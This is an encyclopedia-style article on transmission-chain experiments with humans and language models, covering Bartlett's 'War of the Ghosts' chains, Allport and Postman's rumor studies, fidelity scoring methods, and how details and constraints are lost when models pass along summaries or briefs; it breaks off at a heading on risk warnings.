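# Serial reproduction and transmission-chain experiments with humans and language models

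## How a transmission chain works and what it measures

A transmission chain is an experiment in which a message passes along a line of people, and each person works only from the previous person's version. The party game telephone, also known as Chinese whispers, works the same way, with each player whispering what they heard to the next. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett turned this into a laboratory method in the 1910s, using folk tales and drawings. Psychologists, anthropologists and linguists have since used chains to study which parts of a message survive retelling, what people add to it, and what the changes reveal about the people who made them. In the 2020s, researchers began building chains of language models, the text-generating systems behind AI chatbots.

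### Seeds, links and handoffs

The original message is the *seed*, each person or model in the chain is a *link*, and each passing of the message from one link to the next is a *handoff*. A single inattentive participant can spoil every later version in a chain, so experimenters usually start several separate chains from the same seed. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, illustrate the typical design with four parallel chains of four people each. Experimenters infer the participants' shared biases from how the material changes along the chains, or from how fast different kinds of material degrade.

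*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) is a fairly typical modern example, with 120 chains of three people for each kind of content. The first person in each chain read a story of five or six sentences and then, on a new screen, rewrote it as if retelling it to a friend. The second person read only that rewrite, and the third read only the second person's rewrite.

Because each link sees only the latest version, a detail that one link drops is lost to later links unless one of them guesses it, and the next link can't tell an error from the rest of the message. Some experiments relax this restriction. In the story-writing chains of *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), every contributor saw the original writing prompt as well as the previous contributor's output. Letting a later link see the original is called *source access*, and it limits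 what a chain can permanently lose.

Everyday communication is less constrained than either design. One objection to linear chains is that people hear the same thing from several sources. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) accept that this is true but defend the simplification. People can also choose not to pass a story on, which participants in a chain generally cannot do.

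Bartlett's form of the chain is *serial reproduction*, in which each person reproduces the previous person's version of a story or picture, typically from memory. In *repeated reproduction*, one person reproduces the same material several times, which provides a comparison without transmission between people. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared the two methods by measuring recall of word lists and of closely associated words that the lists left out. When one person recalled a list repeatedly, the number of listed words recalled stayed the same, but it fell markedly along chains of people. Recall of the associated words held steady with both methods. In *iterated learning*, each learner sees examples that the previous learner produced, infers a rule, category or language from them, and produces new examples for the next learner.

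A *prior* is what a transmitter expects before seeing the message. In Bayesian models, it is represented as a probability distribution. Someone who remembers only that a fish in a picture was "fairly wide" will probably draw it close to the width they think is normal for a fish. An *attractor* is a form that versions tend to change toward, whatever seed they started from. Mesoudi and Whiten take the idea from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argued that people reshape what they learn from others toward forms that their existing cognitive biases favour.

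### Scoring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how much of the seed's content a later version still states correctly. The most direct way to score it is to break the seed into separate propositions and count the survivors. For a story about an outbreak of disease, Acerbi used nine items:

- the name of the disease
- that the story took place in the US
- that it took place in a hospital
- the hospital's name
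- that the outbreak was the largest in some number of years
- the correct number of years
- that there were some number of cases
- the correct number of cases
- the likely source

Splitting each number into two items gives partial credit to a participant who remembers that a number was given but gets it wrong. Two coders scored half of the chains and agreed 94% of the time. Counting listed items misses anything that participants invent. It also gives every item equal weight, so a version that keeps eight of nine items scores well even if the missing item was the only one a reader needed.

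Rating scales suit qualities that belong to a text as a whole rather than to any single proposition, such as tone or confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, scored texts from 0 to 10 for how assertive they sounded, and had a language model judge on a five-point scale whether a text presented a dispute as views that people hold or as an analytical framework. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) also tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length along chains of models. Such scores measure the manner of a text rather than its factual content, so two versions can get the same confidence rating without sharing any facts.

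Comparing *text embeddings* takes less work and scales easily, because nobody has to write a list of propositions or train coders. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) used this method on chains of fifteen links, with 20 seeds and five runs of each seed in every condition.

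Embedding similarity mostly reflects topic, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) identifies negation as something it misses. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants that "may" be available scored 0.96 against a version with "may very well", and 0.98 when one of the sentences was negative. Scores also vary a lot by embedding model. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 or 0.97 depending on the model.

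Embeddings do appear to register negation to some degree. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) attributes part of their apparent blindness to an unfair comparison, because negating a sentence usually changes one word while paraphrasing it changes most of them. In the study's controlled comparisons, reversing the meaning moved the embedding more than restating it in 29 of 36 cases. But a retelling that drops a "not" or an "only if" makes only a small edit, so a high similarity score gives little reassurance that the meaning survived.

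Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 links, all of them the same language model, and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived. Hedges, the words that limit how certain or general a claim is, had a half-life of one handoff. The embedding similarity to the original was still about 0.78. The final text was recognisably about the same libraries, but it was a quarter of the original length and had lost most of the qualifications.

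The remaining method is to question a reader who sees only the late version. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) built work briefs out of twelve invented facts (owners of tasks, quantities, deadlines, prohibitions) and had language models pass them on six times. One strong model, used as the reader in every condition, answered twelve questions about each message while seeing only that message. Zeng also searched the messages for the exact original wording. When a strong model wrote compact lists of keys and values, the question score was 8.3 points higher than the exact-match score, because exact matching counts a harmless paraphrase as a loss. With a weak model, the question score was 3 to 5 points lower in three of the five formats, probably because the names and numbers were still there but attached to the wrong things.

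Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adds the answer option "the note does not say", so each fact is scored as right, wrong or absent. This distinction is useful because someone who notices a gap can ask about it, while someone who reads a false statement has no reason to. The questions still cover only what the experimenter thought to ask, and a clever reader may infer an answer that the text barely supports.

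### Constant loss as a benchmark

Suppose that every item in a message has the same chance r of surviving each handoff, independently of the other items and of what happened earlier, and that lost items never return. Then the expected share left after n links is

r^n

If each item has a probability r = 0.9 of surviving each link, on average 59% of the message remains after five links and 35% after ten. The chance that the whole message arrives intact falls faster, because every item has to survive every link. For k items and n links, that chance is r^(kn).

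Real chains often depart from this curve. If the library article had lost details at a constant rate, keeping 34% after 100 links would require an r of about 0.989, and 81% of the details would have remained at the twentieth link. But two thirds had disappeared by then, and the count then settled at around nine details. Zeng's compact lists behaved similarly on a smaller scale. They scored about 97.3% after the first handoff and stayed there, whereas constant loss at that rate would have left 85% after six.

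The loss at one handoff can be a poor guide to the loss at ten. Forgetting alone can make the curve of surviving items flatten out. If each item has its own fixed survival rate, and some rates are lower than others, the items with low rates disappear early and the total then levels off for a long while.

### Telling drift from plain loss

*Drift* is systematic change in one direction along a chain, as opposed to random error. Derex and colleagues describe the effect of random error in chains of people copying the size of a stone handaxe. If each copy is off by up to 3% in either direction, the axes get larger in some chains and smaller in others, so the average across chains stays the same while the spread between them grows. An experiment in which participants resized pictures of handaxes found this growing spread.

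Drift toward a prior has four distinguishing signs. Chains that start from different seeds converge, and independent chains change in the same direction. Links add content as well as dropping it. The experimenter can also predict the endpoint from a separate measurement of the prior.

Convergence is the easiest of these to see. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with very different degrees of confidence, from 2.4 to 7.2 on their scale. After 100 links, the cautious texts had become more assertive and the emphatic ones less so, and all ten scored near 4.4. *Theoretical and empirical evidence for the impact of inductive biases* reports that chains of human participants also converged, whatever the first person saw, on concepts that fit people's existing biases. However, convergence is weaker evidence of prior expectations than it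 looks, because two texts will also end up alike if links merely delete "might" from one and "undeniably" from the other.

Agreement between independent chains shows that their changes are not random. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) analysed a large online game of telephone with spoken sentences, using language models to estimate how probable each sentence was as English. The separate chains moved toward a shared set of linguistic expectations, and the variance in those estimates fell below a quarter of its initial value for nearly all the models. Chains may also agree because certain items are hard for anyone to copy, so that explanation has to be excluded too.

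Additions matter because loss alone cannot produce them. When Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a balanced discussion of data privacy down their chains, the seed contained no numbered or bulleted lists, but the final versions contained 1.13 such structures on average. The density of words such as "framework" and "pillars" also rose from 3.39% to 5.91%, though deleting the surrounding text could raise that percentage without adding any such words.

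The most demanding test uses an independently known prior, because the experimenter must then say in advance where the chain should end up. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, tried to create the prior themselves by teaching one group of students that fish from a certain farm averaged 3.66 cm in width and another group that the average was 4.72 cm. Each group then formed a chain of 18 people who reproduced fish widths from memory, and both chains began with the same 120 widths. The first person's reproductions averaged 4.22 cm in one group and 4.21 cm in the other. By the eighteenth person the averages were 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm.

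The two groups diverged in the predicted direction, but the gap between them was less than half the gap between the averages they had learned, and both ended below those averages. Xu and Griffiths suspected that the students' prior ideas about fish had affected the results. A further experiment without training revealed a general bias that helped explain the shortfall.

### The case of a task instruction

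In practice, an instruction may be restated several times before anyone acts on it. A director tells a manager, who tells a team leader, who tells whoever does the work. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps, also restate instructions. When an agent's working history outgrows the amount of text it can process at once, the system may replace the history with a summary (*compaction*), and an agent that splits up a job writes a new brief for each sub-agent. Liu points out that such systems often write each new summary from the last one, which makes them chains in the sense above. The most important part of an instruction may be a single short *constraint*, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". If an instruction has five constraints and each has a 98% chance of surviving a handoff, any one constraint has a 90% chance of lasting through five handoffs, but the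 chance that all five last is only 60%. Strong models can do much better when their only task is to pass a brief on faithfully. In Zeng's experiment, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six handoffs. But managers and working agents also shorten, interpret and adapt what they receive. It is much less clear how well constraints survive this, and whether they are lost at random or replaced by what the next link would have assumed about the task anyway.

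## Bartlett's serial reproduction experiments and their replications

Bartlett studied psychology as preparation for anthropology, and he began his experiments to find out what happens to a story or a decorative design when one society adopts it from another. He expected the borrowers to rework it gradually until it fitted their own customs, a process he called *conventionalisation*. According to the University of Cambridge's *Bartlett's Intellectual Biography*, he began experimenting in 1914, used the results in a fellowship thesis in 1916, and published parts of the work over the next few years. He then reinterpreted it all in his book *Remembering* (1932).

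Bartlett first used repeated reproduction, which he adapted from the French psychologist Jean Philippe. In 1897, Philippe had people handle a small object with their eyes closed, draw it, and draw it again a month or two later. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, recounts that Philippe saw some details vanish, others grow until they dominated the drawing, and some drawings turn into a generic example of the object. Bartlett kept the procedure but used stories, arguments and simple drawings, and waited much longer between recalls. His friend, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, gave him the idea of passing the material from person to person by suggesting that he use the party game then called Russian Scandal. In the chapter of his book *Experiments on Remembering* that introduces the method, Bartlett said he aimed to study the combined effect of changes made by many individuals.

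### Materials and procedure

Most of the participants were Cambridge students. In the chains, each person read a passage twice at normal speed and wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. In repeated reproduction, participants usually first recalled the passage after about 15 minutes, then again after weeks, months or years. About ten years after her first test, one woman could still recall two of the proper names from a story.

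Bartlett's best-known material is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story the anthropologist Franz Boas published in 1901. Bartlett also used other folk tales, passages of argument, a newspaper report of a cricket match, and drawings. He chose folk tales partly because they came from a society very different from his students' and contained features he expected to change. This choice suited his interest in how cultures borrow from each other, but it makes his results a poor estimate of how much people distort ordinary messages.

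### One story along a chain

In the original story, two young men from Egulac go to the river to hunt seals. Five men in a canoe invite them to join a war party. One refuses because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is. The other travels upriver with the warriors to a town beyond Kalama, where a battle begins. He hears a warrior say that "that Indian" has been hit, though he feels no pain, and he concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

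Even a single recall could change the story a good deal. In one recall reproduced in DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts*, the men come from "Edulac" and are fishing, and the man who stays behind gives "family ties" as his reason. The ghosts become the enemy, which makes the battle easier to follow but removes the young man's discovery that his own companions are ghosts.

Bartlett printed a chain of ten reproductions of the story. In the tenth, two Indians are fishing for seals in the "Bay of Manpapan", which is not in the original, and Egulac and Kalama are no longer mentioned. One man stays behind because his old mother depends on him. The other joins the fight, is mortally wounded and says that he is dying. A companion tells him that he will not die, but he does. The ghosts have disappeared from the events, along with the painless wound, the journey home and the black thing. The connection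 between the battle and the death at sunrise is mysterious in the original, but in the tenth version the man dies of his wound. Some details survived, including the two men at the start and the five in the canoe.

Bartlett saw similar changes elsewhere. Titles, proper names and numbers were among the first details to disappear. Stories became shorter and lost their distinctive features, and arguments shrank to a plain statement of conventional opinion.

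### What Bartlett meant by a schema

To explain these changes, Bartlett borrowed the term *schema* from the neurologist Henry Head, using it to mean an organised mass of past experience that a person brings to new material. Someone recalling a story starts from a general impression and a few details that stand out, then builds a version that makes sense of them. Students who had heard many stories about war could easily reconstruct a death from a wound, but they had no pattern for a man who learns that his companions are ghosts, feels well, and dies the next morning. Later researchers expressed a similar idea mathematically by treating expectations as priors.

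Bartlett's account covers both methods. In repeated reproduction, one person returns to the same material with much the same schemas and expectations, and Bartlett found that the form of the first version often persisted. In a chain, each new reader brings their own schemas and may find something odd that the previous reader had accepted. Bartlett thought that both processes would eventually settle down, repeated reproduction into a fixed individual memory and the chain into a form shared by a group.

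The experiments did not test this account as a modern experiment would. Bartlett added the schema concept years after collecting much of the data, and he had no separate measure of what his participants expected. He judged for himself which changes made a story more conventional. It would have been hard to predict that an English student would supply a dependent mother rather than a wife, even though the change is easy to explain afterward.

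### Complaints about the method

Psychologists have long complained that Bartlett gave loose instructions, reported no statistics and relied on examples he had selected. Henry Roediger and Charles Thompson wrote in 1997 that some of his experiments were "hardly more than controlled anecdotes". Wagoner replies that such critics are judging the work by a definition of an experiment that became dominant in psychology only in the 1960s. Bartlett wanted to see how a whole person deals with meaningful material, so he watched and listened to his participants as they worked and used their remarks to interpret what they wrote.

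Wagoner's defence works better for some of Bartlett's claims than for others. A close reading of one chain can show that a kind of change occurs and suggest how it came about, but it can't show how often it occurs or whether the opposite change is just as common. Bartlett himself noticed problems that more data wouldn't have solved. He thought that laboratory conditions encouraged people to shorten stories, and that people took more care in an experiment than in everyday life. He also admitted that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to an audience.

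### Asking people to be accurate

In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson tested whether errors in recalling "The War of the Ghosts" depend on how people approach the task. Someone who thinks the task is to tell a good story may fill a gap that a more cautious person would leave open. When Gauld and Stephenson stressed accurate recall, nearly half of the usual errors disappeared. Many of the changes that Bartlett attributed to memory may therefore have been guesses that people could have withheld.

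Accuracy instructions have a more limited effect in a chain. Eighty psychology undergraduates, in 16 chains of five, read and immediately wrote out both "The War of the Ghosts" and an American urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker. Half of the chains were told to imagine giving a statement to a policeman, to be as exact as possible, and to leave a blank rather than guess. The others were told to imagine telling a friend. Averaged over both stories and all five links, the policeman versions contained 25% of the original details and the friend versions 20%. The difference was clear for the first three links but had disappeared by the fourth. The policeman group also kept more of the broad themes, 64% against 55%, and that gap did not shrink significantly along the chain.

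Nearly all of the benefit came from the hitchhiker story. The strict instructions did little for "The War of the Ghosts", perhaps because people can't accurately report what they never took in. The scoring counted surviving content rather than invented details, so the result doesn't show whether people in the strict chains also made up less.

### Recalling the story again and again

Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, note that earlier researchers had failed to reproduce Bartlett's finding that one person's errors increase over successive recalls, and had begun to doubt that it could be reproduced. Timing probably explains some of the failures, because people often remember more on later tests when the tests are close together, whereas long gaps leave time for forgetting. Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure closely,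 testing people on "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes and after a week, and retesting as many as they could after six months. They replicated Bartlett's finding. People recalled less over time, and distortions made up a growing share of what they did recall.

Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019), in *Repeated reproduction*, found similar results in French. Eighteen pairs of students who already knew each other read the story, played a game for 15 minutes, then discussed what they remembered and wrote it down together. They repeated the discussion and writing a week later. The researchers divided the story into 42 propositions and scored each as accurate, distorted or missing. Over the week, accurate propositions fell from 20% of the story to 12%, while distorted ones rose from 41% to 49%. In an earlier English version by Brady Wagoner and Alex Gillespie, accurate propositions fell from 15%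 to 10%, while distorted ones stayed at 41%.

These figures make memory look worse than it was, because "distorted" includes rewording that keeps the meaning. In the French experiment, the pairs reworded about two thirds of the propositions they recalled in the second session without changing their meaning. They forgot much of the story, but the share of recalled propositions whose meaning had changed was only 11%, compared with 10% a week earlier.

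The conversations do show the kind of reconstruction that Bartlett described, in which people change a story to fit what they already know. When one pair tried to remember why a young man refuses to fight, one student suggested that he had to go home to see his mother, and the other decided that people counted on him. A similar addition appears in Bartlett's own chain. But ghosts seem to have been less of an obstacle than they were for Bartlett's students. Some pairs reasoned that the wounded man felt no pain because he was a ghost himself, and Mercier and Kalampalikis connect this with a century of ghosts in films and books.

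Mercier and Kalampalikis also tested a much shorter text, a proverb from Ivory Coast saying that anyone who won't let the sun hit their back will not have the moon hit their stomach, meaning that comfort requires some hardship first. Every pair kept both halves of the proverb, but among the ten pairs who had only read it silently, the share of propositions that had changed in meaning rose from 10% to 40% in a week. The data are limited, with only two propositions per pair, but they show that people can reproduce every part of a message and still change what it means.

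All of this concerns repeated reproduction, so it supports Bartlett's claims about one person's memory (or one pair's) more directly than his claims about chains. The word-list comparison in *Bartlett revisited*, by Roediger and colleagues, does support his view that passing material between people damages it more than having one person recall it repeatedly. Correct recall fell along the chains but false recall did not, so false words made up a growing share of the total. Because word lists have no plot, the comparison can't show whether chains also make stories more conventional.

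### The drawings that did not turn into faces

Textbooks often illustrate schema theory with Bartlett's "portrait d'homme" ("portrait of a man") series, in which an ambiguous drawing with that caption turns into an ordinary face over nine reproductions. Carbon and Albrecht (2012) first measured the change in *Bartlett's schema theory*. They asked seven students to rate the first six reproductions, without the caption, from 1 (not at all like a face) to 7 (very like a face). The average rating rose from 3.00 to 6.57, confirming Bartlett's description of the series.

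Carbon and Albrecht then tried to produce the same effect in five experiments with new participants, using Bartlett's original drawing and, in the first three, some new drawings. Each experiment had six rounds of drawing, and separate groups of seven people rated the resulting drawings.

| Experiment | Method | Participants | Delay before drawing | What people had to draw | Average face rating, first to sixth round |
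| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Repeated | 53 | 15 minutes, then a week between recalls | The picture they had seen | 3.04 to 2.84 |
| 2 | Serial | 177 | 15 minutes | The picture they had seen | 4.01 to 3.29 |
| 3 | Serial | 36 | 15 minutes | "The face seen before" | 3.21 to 2.57 |
| 4 | Serial | 6 | 24 hours | "The face seen before" | 1.86 to 1.14 |
| 5 | Repeated | 2 | 24 hours | A face inspired by the picture | 3.64 to 4.57 |

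Only the change in the second experiment was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Bartlett's account predicts. The last two experiments are too small to provide much evidence for or against his account.

The lack of a caption is one possible reason for the failure. Every drawing in Bartlett's series has the caption, but in the second experiment only 13 of the 498 drawings analysed had any part of it, so most people saw an odd shape with no hint that it was a face. The third experiment largely removed this problem, because its instructions mentioned a face and 29 of the 36 participants copied the caption. The drawings still showed no general movement toward faces. Three of the six chains ended more face-like than they began, one of them only barely, and the other three ended less face-like.

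Because the chains went both ways, an experimenter could illustrate either conclusion by printing only one of them. Bartlett's series may be such a case, or his participants may have differed from the German students in some way that mattered. Either way, his series is no longer good evidence that ambiguous drawings generally turn into familiar objects.

### Familiar stories and accurate recall

Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory justifies the conclusion textbooks often credit to him, that memory is inherently unreliable. Bartlett did write that remembering is "hardly ever really exact", but he had deliberately chosen material that was likely to change. His theory that people rebuild a story from what they already know implies that a story that fits their knowledge should survive fairly well. He also gave examples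 of impressively accurate recall and tried to explain them with the same theory.

In Bartlett's own test with familiar material, participants passed on a cricket report. Most were keen followers of sport who knew the technical terms, so he expected them to be very accurate, but they made almost every possible error. He concluded that such reports make only a fleeting impression, however interesting people find them. Familiarity with a subject evidently doesn't help people remember particular names and scores, which they can't work out from knowing how cricket is played.

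The chains with the hitchhiker story gave the idea a fairer test, because many people had already retold that legend and made it more memorable. In a pilot study, readers rated its setting and structure as much more familiar than those of "The War of the Ghosts". It survived only slightly better, with an average of 24% of its details remaining in the students' versions, compared with 21% for "The War of the Ghosts". Similar shares of the two stories' broad themes survived. If chains mainly remove what is unfamiliar to participants, "The War of the Ghosts" should also have deteriorated faster from link to link, but both stories declined at about the same rate.

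## What rumor experiments found: leveling, sharpening and assimilation

During the Second World War, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used transmission chains to study rumors. Stories about naval losses, draft dodgers and waste in the army were spreading across the United States, but it was very hard to follow one from person to person to see how it changed, so Allport and Postman created small rumors in the laboratory. They described the results in a 1945 article, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, and in their book *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947).

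### Passing on a description of a picture

Allport and Postman projected a slide, usually of a dramatic scene with many details, such as a battle or an argument on a subway train. Six or seven volunteers waited in the next room. The first came in, stood where they couldn't see the screen, and listened to someone describe the picture in about twenty details. The first volunteer then told the second everything they could remember, the second told the third, and so on, while an audience of 20 to 300 people compared each version with the slide. Allport and Postman did this with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, police officers and schoolchildren, and told the volunteers to be as accurate as possible.

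Allport and Postman counted details in 11 of their experiments and found that about 70% had disappeared after five or six retellings, although people repeated the description almost as soon as they heard it. The losses came mostly at the start of the chain, though a steady loss of about a fifth of the remaining details at each retelling would have given the same total. The last two versions in a chain were more alike than any earlier pair. Allport and Postman thought that by then the description was short enough to learn by rote and had few details left to lose.

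The audience probably increased the loss of detail. When Allport and Postman ran sessions with nobody watching, participants gave twice as many details on average. The 70% figure therefore describes cautious people speaking in public, and is a poor estimate of how much detail a rumor loses among friends.

### Three kinds of change

Allport and Postman called the loss of details *leveling*. An advertising card in the subway picture, for example, usually vanished after the first retelling.

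In *sharpening*, the details that remain become more prominent. In one series, every version mentioned a boy stealing and a man "remonstrating" with him, apparently because the unusual word caught each listener's attention. Participants could also extend a sharpened detail to other objects. They often kept a falling flower pot, and in one chain they also described a cigar as falling, although the man was holding it firmly between his teeth.

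*Assimilation* is the reshaping of content to fit what people expect, what interests them, or what the rest of the story seems to be about. As people retold the stories, a drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, where Americans expected one to be. A Red Cross truck full of explosives usually became one carrying medical supplies.

This resembles the conventionalisation that Bartlett described, but Allport and Postman had somewhat better evidence that the changes came from the participants, because different groups changed the same kinds of material in different ways. A picture that included some dresses sometimes became a story entirely about dresses, but only when women told it. Police officers made a policeman and his nightstick the centre of the action. Black participants almost never mentioned anyone's race, and one who heard about a Black man in a zoot suit passed on only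 that he was "possibly" Black. These are selected examples, though, and nobody measured what the groups expected beforehand.

The three terms describe results better than they predict them. The advertising card that usually vanished sometimes became the focus of the whole story, and the first outcome can be called leveling and the second sharpening. Allport and Postman said that sharpening always accompanies leveling, since whatever survives stands out more. They also rejected the popular idea that rumors grow like snowballs, and said they didn't need a separate category for elaboration. But some of their battle stories gained a chaplain and extra ruined buildings, which they counted as assimilation. Their experiments are much stronger evidence that rumors get shorter than that rumors don't gain new content.

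### The razor

Allport and Postman's best-known result comes from a picture of a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the razor had moved to the Black man's hand by the final version. Allport and Postman couldn't tell whether this came from hostility, because someone with no particular dislike of Black people could have made the same mistake by falling back on a stereotype common at the time.

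One person can move the razor for everyone who comes later, so the result doesn't mean that most participants made the mistake. If each of six people in a chain has an 11% chance of moving it and nobody ever moves it back, about half of the chains will end with the razor in the wrong hand. A fairly uncommon error can therefore become the usual outcome, as long as the errors all go in the same direction.

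The people in the chains hadn't seen the picture, but researchers on eyewitness testimony later cited the study as evidence that racial stereotypes make witnesses misperceive or misremember what they saw. In *Cite unseen* (1987), Treadway and McCloskey examined how the eyewitness literature had distorted the study. They argued in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989) that the claim about witnesses rested on these inaccurate accounts.

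Boon and Davies (1987), in *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, ran an experiment closer to the one people thought Allport and Postman had done. They showed 107 students slides of a knife attack on the London Underground. The man with the knife was always white, and the other man was white for half of the students and Black for the rest. After 45 minutes, the students wrote an account of the attack and chose between the original slide and one that put the knife in the other man's hand. Students who had seen a Black man and a white man were less accurate, but only if they chose between the slides before writing their account. Stereotypes may affect eyewitnesses, but the effect in this experiment was much less consistent than the razor story suggests.

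### Rumors that people can check

Allport and Postman listed five differences between their experiments and everyday rumors. They thought four made the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors: the audience, the instruction to be accurate, the short delay, and participants' lack of a personal stake in the story. The fifth was that participants couldn't ask questions, whereas someone who hears a rumor at work can usually ask where it came from or what happened.

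Rumors seem to stay more accurate when people can ask questions about them. Nicholas DiFonzo's encyclopedia article *Rumors* describes a laboratory experiment in which chains were more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss the message. It also cites a field study from the Second World War in which soldiers could ask their superior officers whether a rumor was false, and the rumors that circulated among them were highly accurate. Research on wartime regiments suggests that repetition helped as well. Each person in a linear chain hears the message only once, but in the regiments the same rumor kept coming back around, so people had several chances to correct it, although numbers still tended to get distorted.

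Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in a real community and found no sign of distortion. When the issue was important to people, they passed the rumor on much more and also came up with many new ones. A linear chain would have made it hard to tell passing on a rumor from inventing new ones, since each participant produces a single version and any speculation has to go into it.

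Only some groups correct their rumors. DiFonzo writes that rumors in established workplace grapevines tend to be accurate, while those that follow natural disasters tend to be false. In one prison, inmates discussed who was informing on them until they reached a consensus, and then demanded that everyone accept it. A researcher interviewed in Time's *Q&A* thought that a rumor has a fair chance of becoming accurate when people with different opinions actively discuss it, and less chance when only like-minded people pass it around. The sociologist H. Taylor Buckner had proposed in 1965 that the outcome depends on who passes the rumor on, and Lawson (2005) lists expertise in the subject as one of the factors Buckner considered.

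Allport and Postman, by contrast, concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct. But they counted a report as a rumor only if people had no secure standard of evidence to check it against. When a report turned out to be trustworthy, they wrote, people had usually had such a standard, so they doubted that it was a rumor. The soldiers' accurate rumors hardly refute their conclusion, but only because their definition excludes much of what most people would call a rumor.

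### Social information

Allport and Postman thought the most interesting details last longest. But it's easy to decide that a detail must have been interesting after seeing that it survived. Later researchers chose the types of content in advance and compared how well each lasted.

In 2006, Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar compared how well chains preserve social and non-social information. They expected information about relationships to survive better than information about one person alone or the physical environment, because of a theory that human intelligence evolved largely to deal with other people. As Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn recount in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, chains did pass on more of the social information, and more accurately. The chains passed on gossip about something like an illicit affair no better than an ordinary encounter, such as someone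 getting directions.

It's difficult to change how social a text is without changing anything else. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the participants may simply have been better at retelling stories than facts. An older memory experiment by Owens, Bower and Black shows the difficulty. People read five episodes from a student's everyday life, and those who had learned that she was pregnant by her professor remembered more of them. The pregnancy was gossip, but it also connected the episodes into a single story.

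*Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested a related explanation based on how the stories end. The woman in the original non-social story fails to get what she wants, while in the social stories she unexpectedly succeeds. Giving the non-social story a successful ending made no significant difference. But the thesis also found no clear advantage for social stories over non-social ones, and people recalled the gossip far better than the ordinary social story, although the two had done equally well in the original experiment. Unexpected events and high stakes may therefore explain some of what looked like a preference for social information.

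Stubbersfield and colleagues used urban legends, which people already pass on in real life. They first had 106 people rate legends of about 90 words for social information and for information relevant to survival. They then had 60 participants pass social legends, survival legends and legends with both kinds of information along chains. People recalled all three types more accurately than a text about how Cheddar Gorge formed, which had a similar length and number of main points. That comparison is weak because the gorge text isn't a story. People also recalled the social and combined legends more accurately than the survival legends, which is better evidence for a social advantage. However, the more social legends also tended to contain more gender-stereotyped behaviour (the correlation was 0.48), which might have made them easier to remember.

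The advantage was also limited to recall. When another 30 people ranked which stories they wanted to read and which they would pass on, they showed no significant preference for any type of legend.

### Stereotypes

If assimilation is right, details that fit a stereotype should outlast details that contradict it. DiFonzo reports that students in rumor chains did favour stereotypical details, which he attributes to those details being easier to process. But the advantage can take several links to appear. In 2000, Yoshihisa Kashima had chains of five people retell a story about a man and a woman that contained both kinds of detail. The details that contradicted gender stereotypes survived better at first, perhaps because they were striking, but the stereotypical details survived better later in the chains.

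Anthony Lyons and Kashima later found that people prefer stereotypical details more strongly when they think their listeners share the stereotype. This process differs from the one Allport and Postman emphasised, because someone may remember an unexpected detail but leave it out, expecting listeners to prefer a more conventional story.

### Surprise

Assimilation also implies that surprising stories should become more ordinary as people retell them. Breithaupt and colleagues tested this with three short stories, each with seven endings that ranged from predictable to very surprising. In one ending, someone swims in a pond fully clothed. Online participants, in chains of three, read a story and retold it in their own words. Other people rated how surprising each version was from 0 to 7.

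Leveling was much like what Allport and Postman had found. Only 23.5% of the coded details remained after three retellings, and most of the shortening happened in the first. These three retellings lost slightly more detail than five or six had in Allport and Postman's experiments, though the comparison is rough because nobody had told these participants to be accurate.

The level of surprise lasted much better. For the three stories, surprise ratings of the original and final versions correlated at 0.69, 0.86 and 0.93. Surprise may have fallen slightly at the first retelling, by about a third of a point, but it didn't change measurably after that. More surprising endings were somewhat more likely to survive, which fits sharpening better than assimilation.

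The ending disappeared completely from 31% of the final versions. For two of the three stories, the ratings of these versions still correlated moderately with how surprising the original had been (0.46 and 0.43), even though the originals of a story differed only in their endings. Breithaupt and colleagues had predicted that surprise could outlast the events that caused it. They think that people try to surprise their audience about as much as the story surprised them, even if they have to use different events. The effect was fairly weak, however. Among versions without the ending, the average ratings for the different originals of a story varied by two points at most, compared with three to five points among versions that had kept it.

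## How warnings about risk change along a chain

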